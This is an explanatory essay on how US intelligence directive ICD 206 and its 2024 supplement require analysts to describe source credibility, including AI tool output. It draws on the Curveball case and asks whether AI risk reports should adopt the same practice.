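# Source descriptors in AI risk reports: what the US intelligence sourcing directive ICD 206 requires and how far it applies

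## Why readers need to know about a source, and where the US rule came from

A source descriptor is a short passage in a report that explains what affects the quality or credibility of one of its sources. Analysts in the US intelligence agencies write these passages under Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), which dates from 2007. Experts who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) on behalf of governments and international bodies rely heavily on company documents, web pages and papers that no journal has reviewed, and they usually tell readers far less about each source. Whether they should adopt the agencies' practice depends on what it requires of writers, how much work it adds and what readers do with the information.

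A citation number doesn't show readers what kind of source supports a claim. For example, a report on AI risk might include the claim that AI chatbots can help people with no scientific training carry out laboratory work on dangerous viruses, followed by the number 47. Entry 47 in the reference list might be a peer-reviewed paper in a medical journal on a randomized trial that compared volunteers who had a chatbot with volunteers who didn't. It might also be a paper on such a trial that the researchers put online themselves, a blog post in which the company that sells the chatbot describes its own staff's test in two paragraphs, or a social media post with a ninety-second video of someone in gloves holding a phone over a lab bench.

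These sources would give readers very different reasons to believe the sentence. The trial has a comparison group, so readers can see how much the chatbot added to what people manage without it. The company chose which test to write about and has a financial stake in how the result looks. The video records at most one occasion, and nobody can tell from it whether the person was a novice or whether the experiment worked. But readers would see the same number 47 in each case, and an adviser with one afternoon for the whole report will not open several hundred references to find out what kind of source each one is.

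### Finding a source, knowing its kind, knowing how far to trust it

A citation lets the reader find the source by giving its author, title, date and web address. It does this equally well for the video and the journal trial, and it can be complete and accurate even when the source is worthless.

A source type label is a fixed mark or category beside the reference, such as "preprint" or "company publication", that tells readers what kind of source it is without their having to open it. These labels only help readers who know the terms. A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without seeking it. In peer review, other specialists assess a manuscript before a journal accepts it. AI researchers publish many preprints, partly because review can take many months and the model in question may be out of use by then. Grey literature is the broader term for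 reports, working papers, company documents and similar material published outside peer-reviewed journals and books.

Much of what outsiders know about the most capable AI models comes from system cards, a type of grey literature. In a system card, the developer describes a model, the tests (called evaluations) that the developer or others ran on it, and the results. An evaluation may measure what a model can do, such as answer hard virology questions, or what it tends to do, such as how often it gives users false information about its own work. The system card may include only a score and a paragraph of description, without the questions, the data or the full results. Such an evaluation counts as unpublished, even though a summary of it is public.

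Readers still can't tell from the label how far to trust a source. Some preprints come with all their data and code and have held up through two years of attempts to find fault, while some journal articles report a small trial of a model that nobody uses any more. A descriptor can include such details. For the company blog post in entry 47, these might be that the company's own staff ran the test on thirty volunteers, that the company has not released the data, and that it has since replaced the chatbot with a newer version. The citation contains none of this, and the label "company publication" covers only part of the first point.

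Writers can also describe all their sources together in what the directive calls a source summary statement. It covers how strong the sources are as a body, whether they agree, and whether a conclusion depends mostly on one of them. In the best-known failure behind the American rule, a crucial judgement depended almost entirely on one man, and its readers did not know this.

### Curveball and the 2002 estimate

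In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement for senior policymakers, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They wrote with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons, having judged in earlier estimates only that it could have them. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological stocks in 1991 and 1992. President George W. Bush appointed a bipartisan commission, known as the WMD Commission, to advise on improving US intelligence about such weapons. In 2005 it published its account of what had gone wrong.

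The Commission found that the agencies thought Iraq had biological weapons largely because they thought it had mobile plants for making them. They believed this largely because an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, had said the plants existed.

Curveball was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which would not give the Americans direct access to him. That service passed its debriefings to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that gathers information from human informants. Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 reports from him to US agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they saw their service as a "conduit" and that analysts were responsible for judging whether he was telling the truth. The chain of people and organizations that information passes through before it reaches a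 report is called its provenance. Defense HUMINT was the American service nearest the start of this chain, and it did not try to check whether Curveball was telling the truth.

Little of this reached the readers of the estimate. The drafters attributed the claims about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". This was true in a narrow sense, but Curveball had supplied about a hundred reports and the three other informants only one each. An official notice had already identified one of the three, a man with ties to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, as a fabricator. Another withdrew his story in 2003.

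The estimate described Curveball as an Iraqi defector whom the intelligence community deemed "credible". The Commission found that this apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. A lay reader would take it to mean that he was reliable, so this rudimentary source descriptor made matters worse. The agencies had been more careful in a December 2000 report, where they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and added that they could not confirm it. By October 2002 they had dropped this caution, although they had gained little in the meantime except more reports from him.

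An honest descriptor of Curveball could have included several warnings. An American official met him once, in May 2000, and worried that he had a drink problem. The official also noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said a meeting was impossible partly because he spoke none. In 2001 that service reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path his mobile trailers supposedly took, but analysts set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002 a second foreign service, though inclined to believe much of what he had reported, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

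The vague sourcing also misled people inside the CIA. By his own account, the head of the division that dealt with the foreign service heard from its representative in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed this on but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed that the agencies had other streams of reporting. He told the Commission he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". A plain source summary statement in the estimate would have told him how much depended on Curveball.

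Four months after the estimate, on 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell put the American case to the United Nations Security Council. He showed illustrations of the mobile laboratories and described an accident that had killed 12 Iraqis. Curveball was the main source for both, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005). Travel records later confirmed that he had been outside Iraq when the accident supposedly happened. Powell's speech also drew on the Iraqi National Congress informant. Defense HUMINT had issued its fabrication notice about him in May 2002, but nobody had attached it to his original report, so analysts had to remember that the notice existed and recognise which reports were his. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended the meetings to prepare the speech but raised no alarm. He later said he had not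 realised the information came from the informant.

The Commission attributed the failure mainly to the analysts' settled assumptions about Iraq, which made the word of one unvetted informant seem sufficient. Better labelling might not have saved the estimate, because the same analysts would have written the descriptor and they believed him.

A memorandum from December 2002 gives some idea of what they might have written. After a heated meeting about Curveball, an aide to the CIA's deputy director summarized how reliable the reporting on mobile plants was. The aide began by stating that the US agencies had judged the source credible after an exhaustive review, and gave five reasons. Later in the summary, the aide mentioned that the foreign service had refused access and might be lowering its own opinion of Curveball. The Commission thought the summary played down the doubts. The aide sent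 it to the analyst who had defended Curveball at the meeting, and apparently to nobody else, though the aide told the Commission that he would have used it to brief the deputy director. The Commission therefore claimed only that fuller disclosure would have warned policymakers of the risk, and accepted that they might still have believed Curveball.

### The 2004 Act, the Commission's proposals and ICD 206

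The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 17 December 2004, which became law before the Commission reported, created the post of Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies as a group. Section 1019 of the Act, codified as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, requires the Director to make a person or office responsible for the standard of finished intelligence, the reports sent to policymakers. That person or office may oversee analysis in general but may not help produce any particular report. They must regularly review reports in detail, and each review should cover whether the reports "properly describe the quality and reliability of underlying sources", express uncertainty properly, and keep evidence separate from the analysts' assumptions. Congress's intelligence committees receive a briefing on the findings every year.

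In section 1019, Congress told a reviewer to check finished reports for descriptions of source quality. The section itself puts no duty on the analyst, and it does not specify what a description should contain or where in a report it should appear.

The WMD Commission recommended that all finished intelligence carry citations so that users could verify particular statements, and noted that law, science and the social sciences already required this. Analysts generally had to list their sources for internal review, but readers never saw the list. The Commission also wanted readers to be able to open the raw reports where security allowed, because a general description such as "diplomatic reporting" did not give a senior official enough confidence to act quickly. That description is effectively a source type label, and the same complaint applies to "company publication" or "preprint", from which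 the reader learns the type of source and little else.

The Commission expected resistance from some analysts, who might fear that readers who could see the sources would redo the analysis and make the analyst irrelevant. It replied that customers should be able to question judgements and analysts should be able to defend them, and that good analysts would gain standing as a result. Secrecy was a harder obstacle. The CIA's Directorate of Operations tightly restricted access to its most sensitive reporting, and the Commission granted that it often had good reason to do so.

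A companion recommendation addressed the kind of confusion that had let a known fabricator's claims into Powell's speech. Under it, agencies would store a sourced copy of every analysis and electronically flag any report they withdrew or corrected, along with everything that cited it. The legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had offered lawyers such systems for decades.

The Bush Administration (2005) wrote in its response of 29 June 2005 that most of the analytic offices already had procedures for sourcing, and that citations and supporting documents should generally be available to customers. The offices lacked a common procedure until the Director of National Intelligence issued the first ICD 206 on 17 October 2007. The Federation of American Scientists, in *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*, quoted the directive's central requirement that reports contain "consistent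 and structured sourcing information" for all the significant information on which their judgements or confidence levels depend. The stated purpose was to let readers understand the "quantity and quality" of that information, whereas the phrase "multiple sensitive sources" had obscured the quantity.

*The IC's New Sourcing Rules* (2007), a post on the blog emptywheel, highlighted two more provisions. Analysts had to keep a copy of any source that might change or disappear, such as a web page. They were also not to cite finished assessments as evidence of fact unless the original reporting was unavailable. This precaution is sensible because assessments that cite one another can make one informant's claim appear to have several independent sources. The blogger saw little new in the rules and compared them to what first-year college students learn in a writing course.

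The 2015 rules addressed both the reviewer's question about quality and the reader's need for a citation. On 2 January 2015 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued a revised *ICD 203*, its general standards for analysis. The first tradecraft standard nearly repeats the words of the 2004 Act, with "credibility" in place of "reliability", and directs analysts to meet it by using the source descriptors of ICD 206. The present ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, followed on 22 January, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. It replaced the 2007 version, cites the 2004 Act among its legal authorities, and defines the citation, the descriptor and the summary statement separately.

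## The directive of 2015: what ICD 206 requires

ICD 206, which ODNI issued in January 2015, binds every US intelligence agency but covers only some of what each one writes. It applies to a report if analysts wrote it to convey their assessments, drew mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or publicly available information, and wrote it for readers outside their own agency. Each agency nominates the types of report that fit this description, and ODNI keeps the central list. The directive therefore doesn't cover an informant's raw report or a memorandum between colleagues, such as the one about Curveball in December 2002. ODNI's January 2017 directive, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (ICD 208), seems to widen the rule, since it requires sourcing in line with ICD 206 for all analytic products.

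Analysts must give readers enough information to find the sources and judge their "quality and scope", while "avoiding exhaustive source listings". ODNI's *Source Citations*, a technical specification for encoding the endnotes, is partly meant to let the people who gather intelligence count how often analysts use their material, so that they can manage their resources better.

### When analysts must cite, and what goes in the endnote

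A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. Analysts must write one each time they name a source in the text, for example with "according to", and each time a specific part of their analysis depends on a source. Those parts include levels of confidence, for which academic authors rarely cite sources. If an analyst lowers a judgement from high to moderate confidence because of one contrary report, the analyst must cite that report in an endnote even if the text never mentions it.

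A reader who opens the source should see at once why the analyst cited it. If the source's relevance depends on another source, the analyst has to explain the connection in the text. Analysts should also cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form, so a court filing is better than a newspaper's account of it. The 2015 wording covers every kind of second-hand source, whereas the 2007 rule was only against citing finished assessments as evidence of fact.

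Each endnote has nine elements. The table lists them beside an endnote from *Domestic Terrorists Will Pose Increased Threat to Government Facilities, Personnel in 2021* (2021), a report that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote for police and other security officials five weeks after the attack on the US Capitol. The endnote supports a sentence about people who broke windows and glass doors at a DHS building in San Francisco.

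| Element that ICD 206 requires | What the DHS endnote contains |
|---|---|
| Classification of the endnote itself | Unclassified, law enforcement sensitive |
| Originator, author, producer or owner | DHS |
| An identifier that leads to this source and no other | FIR-0020-21 |
| Title, which analysts may leave out for an intelligence report if secrecy demands it | A long title that begins "Individuals Using Hand Held Tools" |
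| Date of issue, publication or posting, or the date of access if nobody knows when it went online | 20 January 2021, with 18–20 January for the information itself |
| Page number, if there is one | None |
| Classification of the information taken from the source | Unclassified, law enforcement sensitive |
| Classification of the whole source | Unclassified, law enforcement sensitive |
| Source descriptor, unless the text already has one | None |

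Three of the nine elements concern secrecy, and a public report could omit them. Any careful reference list contains another five. Only the remaining element, the descriptor, would be new to most public reports, and it is the one missing from the DHS endnote. In the text, the analysts wrote only "according to DHS reporting".

Another endnote in the same report gives much less detail. The analysts cited "DHS I&A Background and Analysis" (I&A is the department's intelligence office) for their count of at least 20 violent domestic terrorist incidents between the 2016 election season and August 2017. They gave no title, date or identifier that would let a reader find the source, but they explained in the text that the count came from a departmental review informed by press releases and press reporting.

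Some new kinds of source won't fit the nine elements. Agencies are to report these to ODNI, which can then publish a separate standard, as it did for open sources and AI output in 2024.

Analysts may follow the endnotes with a second list, of what the directive calls appended reference citations. These provide background, further reading or insights from outside experts whom the analysts consulted, and no judgement may depend on them. Each entry needs a classification marking, a short explanation of why it is included and, if readers can access the material, the details they need to find it. Analysts may not use the list merely to show how much they read.

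### Source descriptors: words and no grade

The glossary defines a source descriptor as a "brief, narrative exposition" about a single source. It lists factors that an analyst might include: accuracy and completeness, possible denial and deception, the age of the information and whether it is still current, technical elements of collection, and the source's access, validation, motivation, possible bias or expertise. "Denial and deception" means an adversary's efforts to hide things and plant false evidence. "Access" means whether the source was in a position to know, and "validation" means whether anyone has checked the source.

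No source calls for all of these. A satellite photograph has no motive, but its resolution or cloud cover may matter a great deal. With a defector, the analyst would think first about access and motivation. In Curveball's case, a descriptor that covered only validation would have been enough to cast doubt on him.

The directive is less clear about when a descriptor is compulsory. A descriptor is one of the nine required elements, and an analyst who leaves it out of the text "shall" put it in the endnote. But the passage on descriptors calls for one only when something about the source's quality bears on a specific judgement, or when the date of the information differs significantly from the date of publication. If descriptors are compulsory only in those two cases, an analyst could cite a routine news story without one.

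The DHS analysts either read it that way or settled for less. Their endnotes for press articles end with the words "Online News Source", where a descriptor would go. The same label is used for a running Associated Press summary of the day's events and a Washington Post report on violent threats in online forums before the Capitol attack. It gives only the type of source, which readers already know from the name of the news outlet.

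A descriptor should preferably appear in the main text, especially when the analyst names the source there. That way, an official who skips the endnotes will still read "according to an engineer who left the programme six years ago".

For intelligence and diplomatic sources, analysts take the descriptor from the source document, so the wording starts with the collectors. An analyst who changes it substantially must indicate the change and give a reason, which makes it harder to present an untested informant as credible without anyone noticing. But a descriptor can be no better than the collectors' account, and in 2002 the Defense HUMINT Service had no vetting of Curveball to pass on.

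Publicly available sources usually come with no such account. Analysts "may devise their own source descriptors" for them, unless the material came through an intelligence agency's own open-source report. Anyone writing an AI risk report would be in this position with nearly every source. The directive contains no model wording and no minimum set of facts to include, such as who paid for a study or whether its data are public.

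The directive does not require analysts to grade their sources. Armed forces in NATO commonly rate a source from A to F for reliability and its information from 1 to 6 for credibility, but an analyst working under ICD 206 has to write a phrase or a sentence. A written description can tell readers why to doubt a source as well as how much. A source marked "C" might be an honest person whose knowledge stops in 2010 or a well-placed official who lies, and a reader with a question about 2009 would want the first. However, descriptions take longer to write than grades, are harder to compare across a long report, and can be just as uninformative. The 2002 estimate, for example, described Curveball only as "credible".

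### The source summary statement, with an example

The directive "strongly" encourages analysts to write a source summary statement but doesn't require one. The encouragement is stronger when the report or its sources are more complex, or when there are more sources. The statement should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which of them matter most to the key judgements, where they meaningfully corroborate or conflict with one another, and any specific subject expertise the analysts used.

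Here is how the parts might fit together in an invented report on a fictional country's wheat harvest. "U" stands for "unclassified".

> We judge that Norland will probably have to import wheat before the spring. Its agriculture ministry, whose officials lose their bonuses if a harvest misses the target, put this year's crop at 4 million tonnes, a third less than last year's.¹ A US agricultural attaché who drove through two of the five wheat provinces in August saw hail damage in most of the fields near the road.² A commercial satellite survey found a normal crop.³
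>
> Endnotes
>
> 1. (U) Norland Ministry of Agriculture; Bulletin 9/2019; "Harvest Results"; 12 September 2019; p. 3; extracted information is U; whole document is U.
> 2. (U) US Embassy, Norland; cable 19-0447; "Hail in the Wheat Belt"; 20 August 2019; p. 1; extracted information is U; whole document is U. The attaché has reported on farming in the region for nine years.
> 3. (U) Cropline Surveys; Report 88; "Northern Wheat Outlook"; 30 September 2019; p. 12; extracted information is U; whole document is U. The firm took its images in June, before the hail.
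>
> Appended reference
>
> (U) Norland Grain Board; Trade Yearbook 2018. We include it for the history of Norland's wheat imports.
>
> Source summary statement
>
> Our judgement depends mainly on the ministry's figure. Officials had reason to overstate the crop, so the true harvest may be even smaller. The attaché's observations support the figure but cover only two provinces. The satellite survey conflicts with both, and we give it little weight because its images predate the hail. An agronomist on our staff estimated how much wheat a storm like this destroys.

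Readers could have inferred from the label "government publication" that the ministry might be biased, but with the descriptor they can also see in which direction. The officials gain from a good harvest and reported a bad one, so their figure is better evidence of a shortage. Without the descriptor of the satellite survey, the evidence would seem contradictory, because a reader who saw only the publication dates would mistake the survey for the most recent evidence.

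The actual summary statement in the 2021 DHS report is less thorough. The analysts said they used government press releases and press reporting, and expressed high confidence in both. They trusted the press releases because the information came from investigations and court proceedings, and the press reporting because it repeated what law enforcement had said about people under arrest. They named no weaknesses and did not say which sources mattered most.

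Their reason for trusting the press is also a reason to doubt it as a second source. If reporters were passing on what the police told them, a press release and a newspaper article about the same arrest are really one source, and their agreement corroborates nothing. The statement was still worth writing, because a reader can work out this problem from it but couldn't have done so from a column of endnotes marked "Online News Source".

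### Copies, late sourcing and exemptions

When analysts cite a source that may change, such as a web page, that leaves no text, such as a phone call, or that their agency does not store systematically, such as a briefing, the agency must keep a record of it for at least one year. If a report states how long its judgements should hold, as National Intelligence Estimates do, the agency must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. The records behind an estimate that looks ten years ahead may therefore be gone five years before that period ends.

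The agency also keeps the complete report, with all its sourcing, as a document of record and sends a copy to the Library of National Intelligence, an archive the agencies share. The directive has no provision for a source that turns out to be false after the report has gone out, although this was the failure that let a known fabricator's claims into Powell's speech. ODNI dealt with the subject separately in a 2020 memorandum on standards and procedures for revised or recalled intelligence products, which is included in its *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums*.

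In a crisis or during a military operation, analysts may send out a report before its sourcing is complete. They must reissue it with full sourcing as soon as they can, and within 30 days. A panel of scientists with a fixed publication date could likewise publish its report on time and reissue it with complete descriptors later.

Exemptions are harder to get. An agency can request one only for a whole type of report, only from specific provisions, and only if it foresees "mission critical circumstances" that will consistently prevent it from complying. It applies in writing to a deputy director at ODNI, who decides.

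### What happens when a report goes to the public

Most of these rules would suit a public report reasonably well, but under one of them, "sourcing information will be removed prior to publication" when an agency intends a report for public release. The glossary defines sourcing information as the citations, appended references, descriptors and summary statements, so the public version includes none of these. The clause makes no exception for sources that are already public, such as a newspaper article or a ministry's bulletin.

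Copies for officials with lower clearances should keep their sourcing information, though the agency modifies it, or removes it if necessary, to protect secrets. The directive doesn't say why the rule for public versions is stricter, but the clause appears in a passage on classification, and the worry is probably that an endnote can expose an informant even when the sentence it supports does not.

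ODNI's directive of 2017 requires the facts, judgements, confidence levels and expressions of probability in a sanitized report to be consistent with those in the classified one. If an agency applies this to its public versions, members of the public may read the same "high confidence" as in the classified report but see nothing that would help them question it.

A redacted report from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shows what readers miss when sources are hidden. *Most Foreign-born, US-based Violent Extremists Radicalized after Entering Homeland* (2017) studies 88 people born abroad who took part in terrorism-related activity. In 2021, as part of a lawsuit, DHS gave a copy to American Oversight, a watchdog group, after blacking out parts of 8 of its 10 pages under a law that protects intelligence sources and methods. Many sentences end with "according to" and a blank. The analysts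 judged that nearly all parents who had brought young children into the country probably held no violent extremist beliefs, but the explanation stops after "We base this judgment on", so readers can see that the analysts had grounds but not what they were.

The officials made those deletions under a statute, not ICD 206, and were more selective than the directive's clause. They left several criminal complaints and a press report visible as sources. The department's 2021 report on threats to government facilities also became public through a records request, with its press citations and summary statement intact. Agencies can evidently release a report without removing every public source.

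Anyone who uses ICD 206 as a model for a public report on AI therefore has to leave out this clause. The directive is a precedent for writing source descriptors, but not for publishing them. An agency analyst who writes that a source has a motive to exaggerate can usually count on the source never reading it. A public report would make such statements about companies and named scientists, who will read them and may object.

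Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold descriptors of preprints and press releases, but a better one when the source is a confidential interview or a test result that a developer shared privately. For these sources, the directive's rule on sanitized copies is a more useful model than its rule on public copies. Under the sanitized-copy rule, the author changes the description as far as confidentiality requires and removes it only if changing it is not enough.

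### How ICD 203 gives descriptors more weight

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive known as ICD 203, sets five standards for all intelligence analysis. The analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources of intelligence, and consistent with nine "tradecraft standards", which are rules of good working method. The first tradecraft standard calls for the use of ICD 206's descriptors and repeats the list of factors from that directive's glossary almost word for word. It goes further than ICD 206 by also covering data and methodologies, so an analyst who relies on a survey or a statistical model has to describe that as well.

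Under the next tradecraft standard, which connects sources to conclusions, analysts must explain the basis for their uncertainty. Their confidence in a judgement may depend on the quantity and quality of the source material, so a reader who has both the descriptors and the confidence level can check whether they match. If the 2002 estimate had put an honest account of Curveball beside its "high confidence", readers could have seen that the two did not match.

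ICD 203 also requires each agency to run a programme that evaluates its reports against the standards. ODNI runs another across all the agencies and prepares the findings for Congress. An analyst who omits descriptors should therefore be told of the omission.

That depends on the programmes existing. The Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that newly hired analysts at US Cyber Command, the Office of Naval Intelligence and two other military intelligence centres received no training in the ICD 203 standards during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cyber Command also had no internal programme for reviewing its reports, though it planned to bring back its evaluation board in the 2023 financial year.

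### Amendments since 2015

ODNI has amended ICD 203 twice without changing the rule on source descriptors. The first amendment, which followed an August 2022 memorandum, changed the position of the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. The second requires agency heads to have their analysts trained in the standards every year, which addresses the gap the inspector general found.

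ICD 206 appears to be unchanged. The Federation of American Scientists lists it under its original date with no amendment, but this is weak evidence because the same list omits the amendments to ICD 203. ODNI's own list, on a website the office has since archived, still includes both directives. ODNI describes the policies on its lists as active, though this list carries a notice that they are "under review for compliance with Executive direction".

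On 2 December 2024, ODNI supplemented ICD 206 with a standard, ICS 206-01, on how analysts should cite publicly and commercially available information. Jason Barrett, the intelligence agencies' executive for open-source intelligence, called it "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

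## The 2024 standard for open sources and AI output

Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), the 2024 supplement to ICD 206, provides the instructions and model descriptors for public sources that the directive lacked. ODNI, as quoted by MeriTalk, said the reasons were the "rapid and continued growth" of public and commercial information and the increasing usefulness of AI.

### Three categories of information

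The standard divides open material into publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence. Pangea Research quotes the definitions in a commentary. Publicly available information includes anything "published or broadcast for public consumption", available to the public "by subscription or purchase", or that a casual observer could see or hear. Commercially available information is data of a type "customarily made available or obtainable and sold, leased, or licensed" to the general public or to non-governmental bodies. It also includes data that companies voluntarily provide for the government's exclusive use. Open-source intelligence is what analysts produce solely from such material to answer an intelligence question. For example, a newspaper article is publicly available information, a satellite image that a company sells is commercially available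 information, and an assessment of troop movements based on both is open-source intelligence.

Pangea Research argues that the categories matter because they affect whether readers can check a source. Anyone can look up a court filing, but checking a finding from a company's database may require an expensive subscription, and the citation should make that clear. With open-source intelligence, readers also need to know that another analyst has already drawn conclusions from the evidence.

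The categories overlap, though. A market report that anyone can buy for $5,000 fits the definitions of both public and commercial information. The commercial category also ranges from cheap subscriptions to data that no private reader can get at any price. A system card on a developer's website is public information. If the developer privately gave the full test results to a government institute, the results would seem to count as commercially available information, although nobody could buy them. Readers therefore need a few words about access as well as the category name.

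### Where the data came from and where to find it

Much commercial data reaches analysts through a reseller. A platform may gather posts from several social networks, add estimated locations, score each post as positive or negative, and sell the result as a single feed. Each step can introduce errors. When the provider is not the original source, the citation should therefore include the owner or creator of the original data, the place where it is hosted, and any changes or additions.

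These details let readers notice when two apparent sources are really one, as with the press releases and press articles in the 2021 DHS report. AI risk reports would need to include them when citing leaderboards, the websites that rank AI models by test score. A score is evidence separate from the developer's claims if the site's owner ran the tests, but not if the owner copied it from the developer's announcement.

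ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) requires agencies to make reasonable efforts to identify the original source of commercial data and to assess its quality and bias. If a vendor won't name its sources, Pangea Research advises analysts to report as much as they know.

The citation should also give "the most stable and permanent location of the data on the internet", or its location in a commercial or government data store. An analyst would cite a statistics office's own database rather than a copy elsewhere, and an institution's web page rather than a social media post with the same information. According to Zubic in *ICS 206–01*, analysts may include direct links but must follow security rules, probably because a click can reveal an agency's interest to the website's owner.

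For sources that change rapidly, the standard keeps ICD 206's requirement to retain saved copies for at least one year. Agencies often keep their own reports permanently, so an official who opens a report after three years may find a dead link and no saved copy of the source.

### Describing credibility, and limiting what nobody has evaluated

Mason writes in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post for the software vendor Babel Street, that the standard requires a source descriptor in every citation. This would settle a question that ICD 206 left unclear. According to Pangea Research, the requirement depends on the type of product. Full assessments need descriptors, a daily media summary must identify its sources but can include less detail about their quality, and internal research files need no formal citations. The two accounts agree that full assessments, the nearest equivalent to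 an AI risk report, need descriptors. The DHS analysts who labeled press articles "Online News Source" in 2021 would presumably have to write more today.

Mason quotes one of the standard's example descriptors, for an imaginary website called PlatformXYZ. In two sentences, it describes the site as hosted by a think tank, with a mission to increase public spending on X and guest authors who write "fact-based, original research but often from Y policy position". That is enough to show the site's leaning without dismissing its research.

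The descriptor also takes little work, because an analyst can write it once and reuse it for every article on the site. But it leaves out details of individual articles, such as whether the data are public or how many people took part in the study. An AI risk report could likewise include one passage about each developer whose documents it cites, but it would still need information about each test.

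The standard also calls on agencies to minimize the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, Federal News Network reported. The Defense HUMINT Service had circulated Curveball's reports with little evaluation. The temptation to share unchecked material is greater with online sources, because an analyst can forward many posts in less time than it takes to check one. Raw posts may also contain personal details about people of no intelligence interest.

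"Minimize" still allows exceptions in urgent cases, such as an unconfirmed report of an attack. A panel that spends months assessing AI risk can rarely cite urgency as a reason.

### What analysts must state about an AI tool

The standard's definition of AI covers any "machine-based system" that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" towards objectives set by people. It includes both a program that picks out tanks in satellite pictures and a chatbot that summarizes newspapers. The rules concern what analysts tell their readers about such tools. ODNI addressed the governance of AI within the agencies separately, in *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025).

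Zubic's checklist for an AI-assisted source covers the tool's name, its performance figures, the origin of its training data, the model version and the relevant settings. For a generative model, which produces text or images on request, Pangea Research adds the prompt and any standing instructions given to the model. Any of these can change the output, so a reader who lacks them can't judge or reproduce the result.

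Precision and recall, the performance figures that Zubic mentions, suit tools that sort things into categories. Suppose a program searches pictures of 10,000 wheat fields, of which hail has flattened 160. It flags 100 fields, and 80 of those are flat. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 80 percent. Its recall, the share of the flattened fields that it found, is 50 percent. An analyst needs precision to judge whether a particular flagged field is damaged, and needs recall as well to estimate the total damage. Accuracy, the share of all fields classified correctly, would help little with either task, because a program that flagged nothing would still be about 98 percent accurate.

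The program's confidence threshold, the minimum confidence at which it flags a field, affects both figures. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms but more missed fields, so readers need to know which setting the analyst used.

These measures fit a generated summary less well, since it has no fixed list of right answers to count. The standard's sample descriptor for generative AI, as Mason quotes it, has no performance figure. It names an imaginary platform, TalkXYZ, and reproduces the whole prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing and its history with "citations from National Geographic". A reader can see from the prompt what the analyst wanted and that the analyst steered the model towards one magazine, but can't tell whether the model used the magazine or made up the citations, or whether anybody checked.

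A fuller citation is possible. In this invented example, analysts return to the fictional country of Norland in 2026 and use a model to summarize its newspapers:

> 4. (U) Quillon Inc., Draftwell version 3.2; record 2026-118; "Hail Damage in the Norland Press"; generated 14 September 2026; p. 2; extracted information is U; whole document is U. Draftwell is a generative AI model. We used its default settings with no standing instructions and gave it the prompt "Summarize what these articles say about hail damage to wheat. Give the province and date for each report." We supplied 140 articles from four Norland newspapers, and the model had no internet access. Quillon does not disclose the model's training data. When we tested the same version on press summaries earlier, 6 percent of its statements had no basis in the articles. We checked 30 of the 90 statements in this summary and found one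 error.

The first sentence contains the ordinary elements of an ICD 206 endnote. The record number leads to a saved copy of the summary and the articles. Saving a copy matters more here than it would for a web page because running the same prompt again may produce a different summary.

Pangea Research compares an AI tool to a human source, treating the tool's training data as its access, its accuracy rate as its reliability and its known failures as its limitations. The comparison needs some adjustment when the tool summarizes documents. Draftwell's information about this year's hail came from the 140 articles, not its training, so readers would learn more from a list of those articles than from a full account of the training data.

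The sentence about checking goes beyond Zubic's list and Pangea Research's, but it is probably the most useful one to a reader. Once analysts have checked a statement against an article, they should normally cite the article, because ICD 206 states a preference for the most original source. They need the AI citation only for claims that depend on the summary as a whole, such as a claim that newspapers reported hail in all five wheat provinces.

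Analysts also have to decide when an AI tool contributed too little to mention. Under such a broad definition, an automatic translation or even a search engine's ranking might count. OSINT Combine's *Citing AI used in OSINT Workflows*, a guide for practitioners, covers when to cite AI and when not to.

AI may help write the descriptors too. In *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, which the CIA published, Emily Harding argued for an approach that would expand the use of tools such as OSIRIS to summarize and translate open-source data and identify biases in sources. If an analyst copied such a tool's assessment of a newspaper into a descriptor, the descriptor would be partly AI output, and readers would have the same reasons to want to know that.

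### What changed from 2017, and the standard in use

The 2024 standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public, so outsiders have to rely on commentators to compare the two. The earlier text did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research, and ODNI also added and updated definitions for public information, commercial information and open-source intelligence. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts, told Federal News Network that the new text ended doubts about whether the rules covered only certain kinds of analysis. The rules apply in every agency, both to open-source reports and to analysis that combines open and secret sources.

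Eliot Jardines once led open-source work at ODNI and now helps run the OSINT Foundation, a practitioners' organization. He thought the examples for commercial tools made citation "much easier to do". He and Wilkinson also welcomed the decision to leave the document unclassified, since companies, universities and allied countries can now use it in training. ODNI (2025) lists the document on its public website, INTEL.gov.

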